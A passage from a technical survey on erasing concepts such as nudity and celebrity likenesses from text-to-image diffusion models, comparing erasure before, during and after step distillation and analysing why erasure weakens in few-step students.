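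The result shows that suitable noise exists, but it is much weaker evidence that a user would come across it, because whoever runs the search must already have the picture. The measure of typicality also depends only on the length of the noise vector, since the log-probability of a vector z under a standard normal distribution is a constant minus ‖z‖²/2. Noise that contains a faint outline of the picture could therefore have a normal length. Still, inversion does not reproduce every image well. When Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church photograph into patches and shuffled them, the match fell to 15 decibels.

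### Erased concepts after further training

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to reverse ESD and UCE. They erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then retrained the model with either DreamBooth or a reversed version of ESD's loss that strengthens the concept. DreamBooth is a standard method for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. A classifier recognised the objects in 74.9% of the original model's images. ESD lowered this to 0.5%, and retraining raised it to 47.0% with DreamBooth and 76.7% with the reversed loss. UCE lowered it to 11.2%, and retraining raised it to 58.3% with DreamBooth and 48.8% with the reversed loss. In a timing test on one object, retraining took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

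These numbers are limited evidence that the model retained the erased objects, because DreamBooth can teach a model subjects that were not in its training data, and Liu and Zhang did not test it on a model that had never been trained on these objects. In a parallel test on painting styles, the similarity score for Caravaggio rose from 0.23 in the original model to 0.97 after ESD and DreamBooth, which suggests that the model learned the style from DreamBooth.

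The reversed loss uses no pictures and should be the better test, but the paper is unclear about which model supplies its target. According to the text, the erased model does. Yet after ESD, a model's concept direction points away from the concept (0.8 − 1.0 in the example above), so strengthening that direction should not bring the concept back. If the unedited model supplied the target, the experiment shows only that an unedited teacher can retrain an erased student.

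Harmless fine-tuning gives cleaner evidence. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. Nothing in the new pictures showed the erased people, so any that came back must have come from the model itself. They ran similar tests with three erased objects and with unsafe content. The figures are the percentages of images that still showed the erased content, before and after fine-tuning:

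| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | Not reported |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

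The first five methods erase by gradient training, UCE by an exact calculation, and MACE by a mixture of the two. Concepts erased by training mostly came back. UCE's erasure lasted, although it had little effect on unsafe content to begin with. In a fourth test, on the character Iron Man, the concept came back less, rising from 0% to 10% for ESD and from 0% to 37% for EraseDiff.

UCE's durability is surprising, because Lu and colleagues recovered concepts from UCE more often than from any other method when they searched for inputs that would produce them. The amount of a concept left in a model evidently doesn't determine how easily unrelated training brings it back. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE lasts because it maps the concept's name directly to something more general, such as "a person", and fine-tuning on other celebrities is unlikely to change that mapping much. They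 found no sign of the concept returning when they fine-tuned a UCE-erased model with a LoRA adapter, and a small return when they fine-tuned all the weights.

The paper also analyses a simplified linear denoiser to explain why harmless data can restore a concept. If the directions in which the new images push the weights overlap with those the erasure cleared, training restores part of the concept. Other celebrities' faces plausibly overlap with an erased celebrity's face in this way. The paper concludes that any overlap makes some return inevitable, but the bound it proves is narrower. The bound depends on the smallest overlap among all the directions in the new data, so it does not guarantee any return if even one direction has no overlap with the concept.

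### From fine-tuning to distillation

Step distillation also changes many weights at once, and people don't normally run it to bring a concept back. The important difference is that Suriyakumar and colleagues' models learned from a set of pictures, while a student learns largely from its teacher. When a prompt names a concept erased from the teacher, the teacher produces a picture without it, so training the student on that prompt should reinforce the erasure. The erasure should therefore survive better under LADD and the original form of distribution matching, in which the teacher supplies the reference images.

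The benefit depends on having prompts that name the erased concept in the distillation set. A developer who filters out explicit images, as Ziv and Sharif did, will probably lose the explicit captions as well. The student is then trained only on other subjects, much like the models trained on other celebrities, and nothing in the training keeps its response to the erased concept from changing. Adding prompts that name the concept would be an easy precaution, as long as the teacher's erasure works on them.

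Real images used in distillation can also bring back an erased concept. Progressive and consistency distillation add noise to a real image and have the teacher continue from there. Lu and colleagues ran a similar test with half-finished pictures, and the model erased with UCE completed the erased object 62% of the time. If the distillation images include the concept, a teacher that still has it but avoids producing it may therefore give the student targets that contain it. With ADD and the improved form of distribution matching, real images could restore even a concept that the teacher had lost.

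Most students inherit whatever the erasure left in the teacher's weights. A student trained from random weights, only on pictures that lack the concept, would have no hidden ability to generate it. How much distillation changes the inherited weights probably matters too. UCE's survival under adapter training suggests that erasure may also survive SCFM, which trains only an adapter, but UCE edits layers that FLUX does not have. EraseAnything works on FLUX, but its extended version takes its central loss from ESD, which was among the least durable methods under harmless fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, so whether EraseAnything shares that weakness is unknown.

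## Erasing a concept before, during or after distillation

A developer who wants a fast generator that does not produce nudity can erase the concept from the teacher before distillation, erase it during distillation, or erase it from the student afterwards. The developer can also train an erasure adapter on the teacher and load it onto the distilled student.

| Route | What it needs | Procedure | Main cost |
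|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Teacher's weights, distillation data | Erase the concept from the teacher, then distil | A full distillation run for each new concept |
| During | Teacher's weights, and the concept's name or example images | Add forgetting to the distillation loss | A full distillation run for each new concept |
| After | Student's weights (some methods also use the teacher) | Erase the concept from the student | Often minutes |
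| Transfer | Weights of a teacher and student with the same architecture | Train a LoRA adapter on the teacher and add it to the student | One erasure run on the teacher |

Only a model's developer can always choose whether to erase a concept before, during or after distillation. FLUX Schnell's teacher is secret, so outsiders who want to erase a concept from the model have to modify the student.

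### Erasing the teacher first

A student that imitates an erased teacher should also learn the erasure. In the earlier example, erasure lowered the guided prediction for the concept's name from 1.7 to 0.3, so a student that learns guided outputs from the erased teacher is trained to predict 0.3.

This works only if the erased model replaces the original everywhere in the distillation recipe. A recipe may use the teacher as the student's starting point, as the frozen source of targets and as the generator of reference images. If the frozen copy is still the original, the target for the concept's name is 1.7 again and training puts the concept back. In SCFM, this would happen in the part of each batch where the unerased teacher supplies the two short steps. The rest of the batch trains the student to match its own predictions, so it would not correct the error. In distribution matching, the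 student's images would differ from the teacher's by lacking nudity, and the loss would train the student to remove that difference.

The real images used in ADD could also reintroduce an erased concept. Erasing the concept from the teacher does not change the adversarial part of ADD's loss, which uses these images. The teacher's part of the loss, which carries the erasure, may influence the student less than the adversarial part, since it hardly affected the student's FID in Sauer and colleagues' ablation. A developer who uses ADD would therefore need to remove the concept from the real images as well.

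The student's starting weights also matter. If the concept has been erased from the teacher but the student starts from the original weights, training has to remove the concept from the student. It does so directly only on prompts that name the concept, so if the developer has filtered those prompts out, the student may keep much of its ability to generate the concept.

Ziv and Sharif erased nudity from FLUX Dev with EraseAnything, which lowered the model's NudeNet rate on explicit prompts from 25.6% to 8.2%, and then distilled the erased model with SCFM. The student was less safe than its erased teacher. They did not repeat the test on SD3.5 because adversarial distillation was too expensive.

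A higher rate in the student does not prove that distillation damaged the erasure. Without erasure, FLUX SCFM's NudeNet rate was already 1.28 times FLUX Dev's. If the same ratio held after erasure, a student that fully inherited the erasure would have a rate of about 10.5%, still higher than the teacher's. The filtered distillation data may also have contributed to the higher rate, since few of its prompts can have reinforced the erasure.

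Patel and colleagues got a much better result with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They erased nudity from the teacher with DUO, a method that trains a model to prefer safe images to their unsafe counterparts, and then ran latent consistency distillation. For comparison, they distilled the original model and erased nudity from that student with CePU, their own method for few-step models. The table gives the number of exposed body parts NudeNet detected in images generated from I2P prompts, and the CLIP score for how well images match harmless prompts.

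| Model | Detections | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 291 | 0.317 |
| Teacher, erased | 21 | 0.313 |
| Teacher erased, then distilled | 20 | 0.303 |
| Student, no erasure | 290 | 0.302 |
| Student, erased after distillation | 19 | 0.302 |

By these measures, the erasure survived distillation, and the order made no difference to safety or prompt matching. However, counts as small as 20 vary by four or five from chance alone, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two students. The two orders also used different erasure methods, so a better method could have hidden a weakness of one order.

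The methods differed much more in compute than in results. Distillation took about 24 hours on four A5000 graphics cards, or 96 card-hours, while CePU took about 15 minutes on one card. Patel and colleagues conclude that direct erasure takes far less compute, which is right for anyone who already has the student. A developer who has not yet distilled the model needs one distillation run either way and saves compute only on later changes. Erasing twelve concepts one at a time, as complaints came in, would take about 1,150 card-hours if each one required a new distillation, and about 99 if the developer distilled once and then edited the student.

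Other recipes can take less compute, as SCFM does, or far more. Patel and colleagues cite 32 A100-hours for latent consistency distillation and about 2,600 A100-hours (36 hours on 72 A100s) for distribution matching.

Research on language models suggests that erasing a concept before distillation could still be worthwhile. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a little fine-tuning can restore abilities that a language model has learned to suppress. They then trained a randomly initialised student on the suppressed model's outputs. The student learned to behave like that model without acquiring the hidden ability, and the removal became much harder to undo.

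Student image generators may not get this benefit, because they usually start from their teacher's weights, and Sauer and colleagues' student failed when it started from random ones. Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise in which they added noise to the weights of a copy of the suppressed model, then distilled the original suppressed model into that copy. More noise made the removal more robust, but training required more compute. The same method might work for image generators, but Patel and colleagues' comparison does not show whether even ordinary distillation makes erasure harder to undo, because they counted nudity in generated images and did not try to bring the concept back.

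### Forgetting as part of the distillation loss

A developer can leave the teacher unedited and change what the student learns from it. *Score Forgetting Distillation* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) does this with a loss similar to distribution matching, which compares a frozen teacher's predictions with those of a second denoiser trained on the student's images.

Score Forgetting Distillation (SFD) allows the two networks to receive different prompts. Without the weights for different noise levels, its loss is the average of

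L(c₁, c₂) = ‖x_teacher(z, c₁) − x_second(z, c₂)‖²

where z is a noisy version of an image that the student made for prompt c₂, and each x is a prediction of the clean image. For a prompt worth keeping, c₁ and c₂ are the same, and the loss is ordinary distillation. To forget Brad Pitt, Chen and colleagues set c₂ to "brad pitt" and c₁ to "a middle aged man". The student then learns to answer the actor's name with the teacher's idea of a middle-aged man. The total loss is

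λ · L(keep, keep) + μ · L(substitute, forget)

where λ and μ set the balance between quality and forgetting. Training alternates between the second denoiser and the student. In practice Chen and colleagues use a modified form of the loss, because the second denoiser never fully catches up with the student.

Training requires only the teacher and a list of prompts, not images. The teacher still contains the concept, but that doesn't undermine the erasure here, because training never compares the student's images for "brad pitt" with the teacher's output for that name. An unerased teacher is a problem only when it supplies the target for a forbidden prompt.

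Chen and colleagues tested the combined loss on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, by replacing aeroplanes with cars. When given the aeroplane label, the one-step student produced images that a classifier did not recognise as aeroplanes 99.6% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a many-step model erased with ESD. The student also had a better (lower) FID on the other nine classes, 5.35 against 12.68.

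They then compared forgetting during distillation with a two-stage version that distils first and applies the forgetting loss afterwards. With enough training, forgetting during distillation did better on both measures. But the second stage needed only about 1,500 steps to reach 99.5% forgetting and an FID of 5.73, so a developer who already has a distilled student would lose little by applying the forgetting loss to it.

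The text-to-image results come from the two-stage version, so they are evidence about erasing a concept after distillation, while the teacher is still available. On I2P prompts, 28.5% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 26.9% from its one-step student were inappropriate. The forgetting stage lowered the student's figure to 11.0%, a 59% cut. ESD lowered the many-step model's figure to 16.9%, a 41% cut. A student can evidently end up safer than an erased many-step model, at least when its erasure method is better.

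Erasure also worked well for celebrities. A face detector recognised Brad Pitt in 60.6% of the original model's images and 2.5% of the student's, and Angelina Jolie in 73.8% and 1.1%. Fewer than 2% of the student's images had no face, compared with about a third of ESD's, so ESD had often removed the person along with the identity.

Chen and colleagues tried one form of forgetting during text-to-image distillation. They replaced the empty prompt in the teacher's guidance formula with nudity keywords, so the student learned from outputs steered away from those words. This lowered the share of inappropriate images only from 26.9% to 21.0%.

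SFD needs a prompt to redirect. Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, developed a method for generators that take no prompt, using example images of what the student should forget. Their starting point is that ordinary training finds the best denoiser for a given collection of images. Inverse distillation runs the problem backwards and looks for the collection for which a given denoiser is the best. For any distribution of images p, it measures

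D(p) = Loss(teacher, p) − Loss(best denoiser for p, p)

This difference cannot be negative, and it is zero when p is the distribution the teacher was trained on. Ordinary distillation adjusts the student until D is zero for the student's images.

Leonov and colleagues instead calculate D for a mixture of the student's images and the examples to forget. Write the teacher's training distribution as

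p_train = π · p_forget + (1 − π) · p_keep

where π is the share of images to forget. The mixture is

p_mix = ρ · p_forget + (1 − ρ) · p_student

They prove that if ρ equals π, the best possible student generates exactly p_keep. At the optimum, p_mix must equal p_train. The first terms of the two are already identical, so the second terms must be too, which means p_student = p_keep.

For example, suppose that 20% of the training images show cars or trucks and the developer wants the student to forget both. The examples of cars and trucks make up 20% of the mixture, which already matches the teacher's share. If the student also generated cars and trucks 20% of the time, their total share would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. That is above the teacher's share, so the loss pushes the student to generate fewer.

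The theorem assumes a perfect teacher, training that reaches the optimum, and examples that represent everything the developer wants to remove. It also describes only the images the student generates. A student that starts from the teacher's weights could satisfy the theorem and still relearn cars from a short fine-tuning run.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 came fairly close to the theory in one of two settings. With a score-based teacher and ρ at the theoretical value of 0.2, the share of cars in the student's images fell from 10.1% to 1.1%, and the share of trucks fell from 10.7% to 1.3%. The FID on the remaining classes was 3.15, compared with 2.82 for a student distilled from a teacher trained without cars or trucks, so forgetting reduced quality only slightly.

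With a flow-matching teacher, ρ = 0.2 still left about 3% of each class, and the best setting was 0.6. But at ρ = 0.9, flow-matching training broke down, and the score-based student generated cars and trucks about as often as the original teacher. In long flow-matching runs, the forgotten classes often disappeared early and began to return after about 20,000 updates. Leonov and colleagues attribute this to their particular flow-matching setup rather than the method, but a developer would still have to measure the student during training to know when to stop.

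This method would be difficult to apply to nudity in a large text-to-image model, because the developer would need a representative collection of explicit images and an estimate of their share of the training data. Leonov and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They got similar results when they started from an already distilled student.

### Erasing the finished student

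Most people who download a few-step model can only edit it after distillation. Ziv and Sharif applied ESD, EraseAnything and UCE to both the teacher and the student in each pair. They applied UCE to the layers that first take in the encoded prompt, because SD3.5 and FLUX lack the cross-attention layers it normally edits.

The table shows the NudeNet rate on explicit prompts after erasure, with the relative cut in brackets. The last column shows what the student's rate would have been if erasure had cut it by the same proportion as the teacher's.

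| Method | Pair | Teacher | Student | Student with the teacher's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | SD3.5 | 8.2% (66%) | 15.0% (53%) | 10.9% |
| ESD | FLUX | 5.7% (78%) | 8.4% (74%) | 7.3% |
| EraseAnything | SD3.5 | 14.8% (39%) | 29.9% (7%) | 19.7% |
| EraseAnything | FLUX | 8.2% (68%) | 16.3% (50%) | 10.5% |
| UCE | SD3.5 | 18.5% (24%) | 22.5% (30%) | 24.6% |
| UCE | FLUX | 21.1% (18%) | 27.8% (15%) | 27.0% |

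The student is less safe than its teacher in every row, and Ziv and Sharif conclude that erasure is less effective on few-step models. The relative cuts clearly support this conclusion in only three of the six rows: EraseAnything on both pairs and ESD on SD3.5. In the other three, the difference between the cuts is small enough to be chance, and UCE did slightly better on Turbo than on its teacher.

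At least part of each gap comes from the student's higher starting rate. After ESD, Turbo's rate was 6.8 percentage points above its teacher's. About 2.7 of those points would have remained even if ESD had worked equally well on both models, and the other 4.1 come from weaker erasure in Turbo. With UCE on SD3.5, the higher starting rate accounts for the whole gap.

With the other nudity detector, SD-Checker, the relative cut in detected nudity was smaller on the student than on the teacher in all six rows, although for UCE the differences were under two percentage points. ESD cut the rate by 28% on SD3.5 Large but 14% on Turbo, and by 47% on FLUX Dev but 35% on FLUX SCFM. The evidence that ESD works less well on students is therefore stronger than it would be from the NudeNet figures for FLUX alone.

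EraseAnything clearly failed on Turbo. It reduced the number of images that NudeNet flagged by only 7%, while lowering the HPSv2 quality score from 0.287 to 0.275, a large drop on that scale. On the milder I2P prompts, the share of images NudeNet flagged rose slightly, from 4.5% to 4.7%.

FLUX Schnell also resists erasure. ESD cut its NudeNet rate by 24%, EraseAnything by 32% and UCE by 22%. Schnell started at 23.5%, below FLUX Dev, so a high starting rate cannot explain the resistance. Without a comparison to the model Schnell was actually distilled from, we cannot tell how much of the resistance came from distillation.

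These figures depend on how strongly Ziv and Sharif applied each method. They searched for settings that removed as much unsafe content as possible while preserving ordinary images, so each row shows one compromise between the two. A stronger setting might make a student as safe as its erased teacher but ruin its images. A fuller comparison would vary the strength on both models and compare safety at equal image quality.

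Patel and colleagues tried existing erasure methods on two distilled models from the Stable Diffusion family and found large differences between them. They counted exposed body parts in images generated from several sets of prompts, most of them designed to get past safety measures. UCE removed 70% of the detections from a few-step version of DreamShaper but only 39% from SD-Turbo. For ESD-x, the figures were 70% and 22%. ESD-u removed 96% from SD-Turbo, but it made images match harmless prompts much less closely, lowering the CLIP score from 0.313 to 0.259.

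DUO did much better, although its developers designed it for many-step models. It removed about 90% of the detections from both students and changed harmless images relatively little. So only some erasure methods made for teachers fail on students, and how badly they fail depends on the student.

### Training an adapter on the teacher and loading it on the student

If an erasure method works well on the teacher but badly on the student, a developer can try transferring the edit from the teacher to the student. In *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced small erasure adapters that can be trained on one version of Stable Diffusion and loaded onto other models derived from it. They designed the adapters for customised many-step models rather than distilled ones.

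In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) found that adapters trained to control a many-step model also worked on its distilled versions without retraining, which suggests that the two represent concepts in similar ways. A LoRA adapter adds the same weight changes to the student as to the teacher, although their original weights differ. For the adapter to work on both, the architectures have to match and the student's layers have to play roughly the same roles as the teacher's.

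Ziv and Sharif tested this with EraseAnything, which already comes as a LoRA adapter. In both model families, the transferred adapter brought the student's unsafe rate closer to the erased teacher's than any other approach they tried, but did not fully match it. An adapter trained on SD3.5 Large therefore worked better on Turbo than one trained on Turbo. Turbo can be made safer, and much of EraseAnything's failure on Turbo must come from the adapter's training.

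The FLUX result also helps explain what went wrong when Ziv and Sharif erased the teacher first. If T is FLUX Dev's weights, E the changes made by erasure and D those made by distillation, both routes end with roughly T + E + D. When erasure comes first, E is already present during distillation, so D may partly cancel it. Transfer rules this out because E is added after distillation has finished. The transfer route produced the safer student, as expected if distillation had undone some of the erasure in the other route. This inference rests on only one pair of models and assumes that Ziv and Sharif used equally strong adapters in both routes.

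Transferring an erasure adapter from teacher to student takes little compute because it needs no new distillation, and one adapter might work for several students of the same teacher. However, it is a weak protection for open models because users can leave out an adapter distributed as a separate file. Merging the adapter into the student's weights prevents this, unless the original student is already public.

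### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

Ziv and Sharif found no route that made a student as safe as its erased teacher. Patel and colleagues found two, with 20 and 19 detections for the students against 21 for the teacher. The most important difference between the studies is probably how the students compared with their teachers before erasure. Patel and colleagues' student started at almost the same level as its teacher, so an equal reduction was enough to make the two equally safe. In Ziv and Sharif's study, FLUX SCFM and Turbo started well above their teachers, so erasure would have had to work better on them than on the teachers to reach the same rate.

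The prompts also differed. Ziv and Sharif used explicit prompts, which could more easily reveal a weakened erasure. Patel and colleagues counted few flagged images, so they may have missed a difference that would be obvious among thousands.

The choice of method probably explains most of the disagreement about erasing a concept after distillation. Ziv and Sharif compared the routes using only EraseAnything, which was designed for many-step models and did badly on students. Patel and colleagues used a method they had built for few-step models. Chen and colleagues and Leonov and colleagues, who also designed their losses for fast generators, likewise found that forgetting after distillation worked nearly as well as forgetting during it. For a developer with a suitable method, the order seems to affect cost more than safety, and editing the student is cheaper. No one has yet tested whether erasing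 first would make the concept harder to restore, as the language-model experiments suggest it might.

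## Why erasure weakens in few-step models and what has been built for them

ESD and EraseAnything remove less nudity from SD3.5 Turbo than from its teacher, although the two models have the same architecture. Ziv and Sharif examined three possible causes: a conflict between training for speed and training for erasure, the student's sensitivity to small changes, and the concept direction that ESD trains a model to move away from. Their measurements are evidence against a direct conflict and partly support the other two explanations.

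### Speed and erasure

A gradient is a list of how much a loss would change with a small change in each weight, and training uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. If making a model fast meant undoing its erasure, the gradients of the speed and erasure losses would point in opposite directions, with a cosine near −1. A cosine of 0 means the gradients are unrelated.

Ziv and Sharif ran the first eighth of SCFM training on SD3.5 Large and FLUX Dev. Every eight steps, they also calculated the ESD gradient for "nudity" on the same adapter weights, without applying it. The average cosine similarity between the ESD and SCFM gradients stayed between −0.016 and 0.011 for both models at low, middle and high noise.

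A direct conflict is therefore unlikely for SCFM, but the test is weaker evidence than it looks. Two gradients over millions of weights are nearly perpendicular unless something aligns them, so one would expect a cosine near zero by default. The test also doesn't cover the adversarial distillation that produced Turbo and Schnell. Finally, Ziv and Sharif measured models from which nothing had been erased, so the result doesn't show whether distillation weakens an existing erasure.

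### Sensitivity to small changes

To measure sensitivity, Ziv and Sharif added noise to 500 photographs and nudged each noisy latent by a thousandth of its length in eight random directions. They recorded the largest change in the predicted velocity relative to the size of the nudge, then repeated the test with nudges to the weights. The table gives the median ratio of each few-step model's sensitivity to that of its many-step reference, along with measurements of the concept direction for "nudity".

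| Few-step model and reference | Sensitivity to latent | Sensitivity to weights | Cosine between concept directions | Length of concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX SCFM, FLUX Dev | 1.01× | 1.07× | 0.64 | About 1.4× |
| SD3.5 Turbo, SD3.5 Large | 1.81× | 2.32× | 0.30 | 1.2× to 3.9× |
| FLUX Schnell, FLUX Dev | 4.78× | 4.37× | 0.07 | 2× to 5× |

FLUX Dev may not be Schnell's teacher, so some of the difference between them may not come from distillation. Schnell's sensitivity ratio for the latent stayed between 3.7 and 4.9 when Ziv and Sharif varied the number and size of the nudges, so the result does not depend much on those choices.

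High sensitivity should, if anything, make a model easier to edit, because a small change to the weights has a larger effect. But the edit also damages unrelated images, so a developer who wants to keep image quality probably has to accept weaker erasure. The few-step models were most sensitive near pure noise, which is also where a method like ESD gets much of its training data. ESD trains on the model's own partly denoised images, and a four-step student passes through only four noise levels, mostly high ones.

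### A distorted concept direction

Turbo and Schnell have guidance built into their prompted predictions but not their unprompted ones, so distillation can change both the length of the concept direction and where it points.

A prediction with two numbers is enough to show how. Suppose the teacher predicts (1, 0) for the empty prompt and (1, 0.2) for "nudity". Its concept direction is (0, 0.2), so the concept affects only the second number. A student with a guidance scale of 3.5 baked in learns to answer "nudity" with

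(1, 0) + 3.5 × (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.7)

Suppose also that the student's unprompted prediction drifts slightly, from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0). Its concept direction is then (1, 0.7) − (0.8, 0) = (0.2, 0.7), which is 3.6 times as long as the teacher's and points 16 degrees away from it, a cosine of 0.96. ESD's target for the student is (0.8, 0) − (0.2, 0.7) = (0.6, −0.7). Training therefore lowers the first number in the student's prompted prediction from 1 to 0.6, although that number has nothing to do with nudity.

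In real models the concept direction is much smaller relative to the whole prediction than in the example, so the same drift does more harm. At a guidance scale of 1, FLUX Dev's concept direction had a length of 17.8, while its predictions had lengths of around 700. To match that ratio more closely, suppose the teacher's direction in the example were (0, 0.025). The student's would then be (0.2, 0.0875), and the cosine between them would fall to 0.40.

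In this example, the concept direction is longer because of baked-in guidance and rotated because of drift. This is consistent with Ziv and Sharif's measurements, in which raising FLUX Dev's guidance scale from 1 to 3.5 made its concept direction 3.6 times as long but only moved its cosine with Schnell's direction from 0.055 to 0.068. Their claim that baked-in guidance is a main cause of the distortion is therefore well supported for the length but hardly at all for the rotation.

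Turbo doesn't quite fit the example either. If it had kept the teacher's full concept direction, multiplied by 3.5, a cosine of 0.30 would make its own about 12 times as long as the teacher's, but Ziv and Sharif measured at most 3.9 times. The comparison is rough because Turbo's real guidance scale is secret and the cosine is an average over noise levels. Still, either Turbo's prompted prediction poorly matches the teacher's guided prediction on these latents, or its unprompted prediction has also drifted towards the concept.

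### How well the explanations fit

Shortening the concept direction during training made erasure worse, which suggests that a long direction isn't what weakens erasure. FLUX Dev and FLUX SCFM take the guidance scale as an input, so Ziv and Sharif trained EraseAnything at a scale of 1 and then ran the models at their normal settings. The share of images flagged by NudeNet rose from 8.2% to 13.8% for FLUX Dev and from 16.3% to 26.3% for FLUX SCFM, and quality did not improve. This fits ESD's loss, which at the start of training is (1 + η)² times the squared length of the concept direction, so a longer direction gives a stronger training signal.

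The sensitivity explanation also fits FLUX SCFM poorly. The model is almost exactly as sensitive as its teacher, FLUX Dev, yet EraseAnything cut its unsafe rate by 50%, compared with 68% for the teacher. Something else must explain that gap, perhaps the moderate rotation of FLUX SCFM's concept direction.

Across the three few-step models, ESD erased less where distortion was greater, cutting the NudeNet rate by 74% on FLUX SCFM, 53% on Turbo and 24% on Schnell. EraseAnything did not follow this pattern and did far worse on Turbo than on Schnell. The evidence linking distortion to weaker erasure is thin, because it comes from only three models and the pattern holds for one method but fails for another.

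Two earlier results suggest that the problem arises during training on the student. UCE, which does no training and doesn't use the concept direction, showed no consistent disadvantage on students. An EraseAnything adapter trained on SD3.5 Large worked better on Turbo than one trained on Turbo itself. Either a misleading direction or unstable training of a sensitive model could explain both results.

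The teacher's concept direction may also not be the right standard for a student. The student generates images from its own predictions, so the direction that matters for erasing nudity from it may differ from the teacher's. Ziv and Sharif call their analysis diagnostic and leave a full causal account open. One way to get closer to such an account would be to distil several students from one teacher at different guidance scales, then erase the same concept from each.

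### DICE

Ziv and Sharif used the diagnosis to design DICE (Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure). Despite the name, it runs after distillation and needs only the finished student. It trains a LoRA adapter on the layers where prompt and image exchange information, for 100 steps, which takes about five minutes on one H100 chip. The loss has three terms:

L = L_ESD + λ₁ L_attention + λ₂ L_anchor

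The first term is ESD's loss, with the student's own concept direction, distorted or not. The second is EraseAnything's penalty on attention to the concept's word. It doesn't depend on the concept direction, so it offers a second way to suppress the concept if that direction misleads. The third is

L_anchor = ‖v_new(z, c) − v_frozen(z, c)‖²

where v_frozen is the student's prediction before erasure. An obvious alternative would be the target of ordinary flow-matching training, x₁ − x₀. But a few-step student doesn't match that target even before anyone edits it, so training on it would pull the weights away from their few-step behaviour from the outset. The frozen student gives a loss of exactly zero at the start, and the term begins to act only when the other two move the model.

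In the paper's formulation, the anchor also uses the concept prompt, so it directly opposes ESD's loss. In the example, the student predicts (1, 0.7) for "nudity", and ESD's target is (0.6, −0.7). If the two terms have equal weight, the best compromise is the midpoint, (0.8, 0), which is the student's prediction for the empty prompt. An anchor of that strength would therefore make the model ignore the word "nudity" rather than steer away from it.

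DICE also changes the latents used in training. The frozen student generates a finished picture of the concept, and DICE mixes it with fresh noise, as in ordinary flow-matching training, so every training latent lies on the straight path between noise and picture. DICE draws the noise level σ uniformly between 0 and 1, so training no longer concentrates on the high noise levels where the student is most fragile. Most of these noise levels never occur when a four-step student runs, so the method relies on the edit carrying over from one level to another.

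The table shows results on explicit prompts, with four steps per image.

| Student | NudeNet, before → after | Best earlier method | SD-Checker, before → after | HPSv2 quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 32.3% → 3.2% | 15.0% (ESD) | 66.5% → 43.1% | 0.287 → 0.283 |
| FLUX Schnell | 23.5% → 4.6% | 16.1% (EraseAnything) | 56.2% → 26.9% | 0.291 → 0.289 |
| FLUX SCFM | 32.8% → 5.3% | 8.4% (ESD) | 70.7% → 42.2% | 0.278 → 0.277 |

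By NudeNet's count, Turbo and FLUX SCFM treated with DICE are slightly safer than their teachers treated with ESD, which had rates of 8.2% and 5.7%. SD-Checker gave the opposite ranking, flagging 38.9% and 32.5% of the teachers' images and a larger share of the students'. The detectors may differ because SD-Checker responds to a sexual theme even when no body part is exposed. With five attempts per prompt on Turbo, SD-Checker still flagged at least one image for 75% of prompts, while NudeNet did so for 12%.

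DICE's lead also depends on the prompts. On the milder I2P prompts, ESD did about as well as DICE on FLUX SCFM, with NudeNet flagging 1.8% of images for both. On violence, DICE beat every earlier method on all three models, but the Q16 detector still flagged between 22% and 38% of its images. Prompts written to defeat erasure still often succeed against all of these methods, though least often against DICE.

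DICE lowers image quality slightly at four steps and more at one. Turbo's one-step HPSv2 score fell from 0.255 to 0.243, a large drop on that scale. FLUX SCFM's images also matched harmless captions less well after DICE than after any other method tested.

Ziv and Sharif then removed one design choice at a time. Each cell gives the NudeNet rate and the four-step HPSv2 score.

| Student | Full DICE | Latents from the student's own half-finished pictures | Flow-matching target as anchor |
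|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 3.2%, 0.283 | 2.7%, 0.265 | 12.5%, 0.277 |
| FLUX Schnell | 4.6%, 0.289 | 8.0%, 0.279 | 10.3%, 0.288 |
| FLUX SCFM | 5.3%, 0.277 | 1.3%, 0.265 | 6.0%, 0.275 |

The frozen-student anchor mattered a lot on Turbo and Schnell but very little on FLUX SCFM, which fits the sensitivity explanation because FLUX SCFM is the student with normal sensitivity. The results for latents are harder to reconcile with the diagnosis. Training on half-finished pictures, where the concept direction is most distorted, erased more nudity from Turbo and FLUX SCFM but badly damaged their images. The distortion therefore seems to make erasure damage images rather than fail to remove the concept, and methods look weak on students partly because developers have to apply them less strongly.

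All of these tests used the attention loss, so they don't show how much of DICE's advantage comes from it. Ziv and Sharif also didn't apply DICE to the teachers. It might be a stronger method on them too, in which case the gap between teachers and students would remain.

### CePU

Patel and colleagues found the problem in a different family of methods, preference methods such as DUO. These methods compare a safe and an unsafe image for the same unsafe prompt, but they can't directly compute how likely the model is to generate a given image. Instead, they add noise to the image and measure how well the model predicts that noise.

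For an ordinary diffusion model this is a good substitute. Stable Diffusion's older versions mix a clean image x₀ with noise ε as

x = √α x₀ + √(1−α) ε

where α falls as noise increases. If the model predicts the noise as ε̂, its estimate of the clean image is

x̂ = (x − √(1−α) ε̂) / √α

and a line of algebra gives

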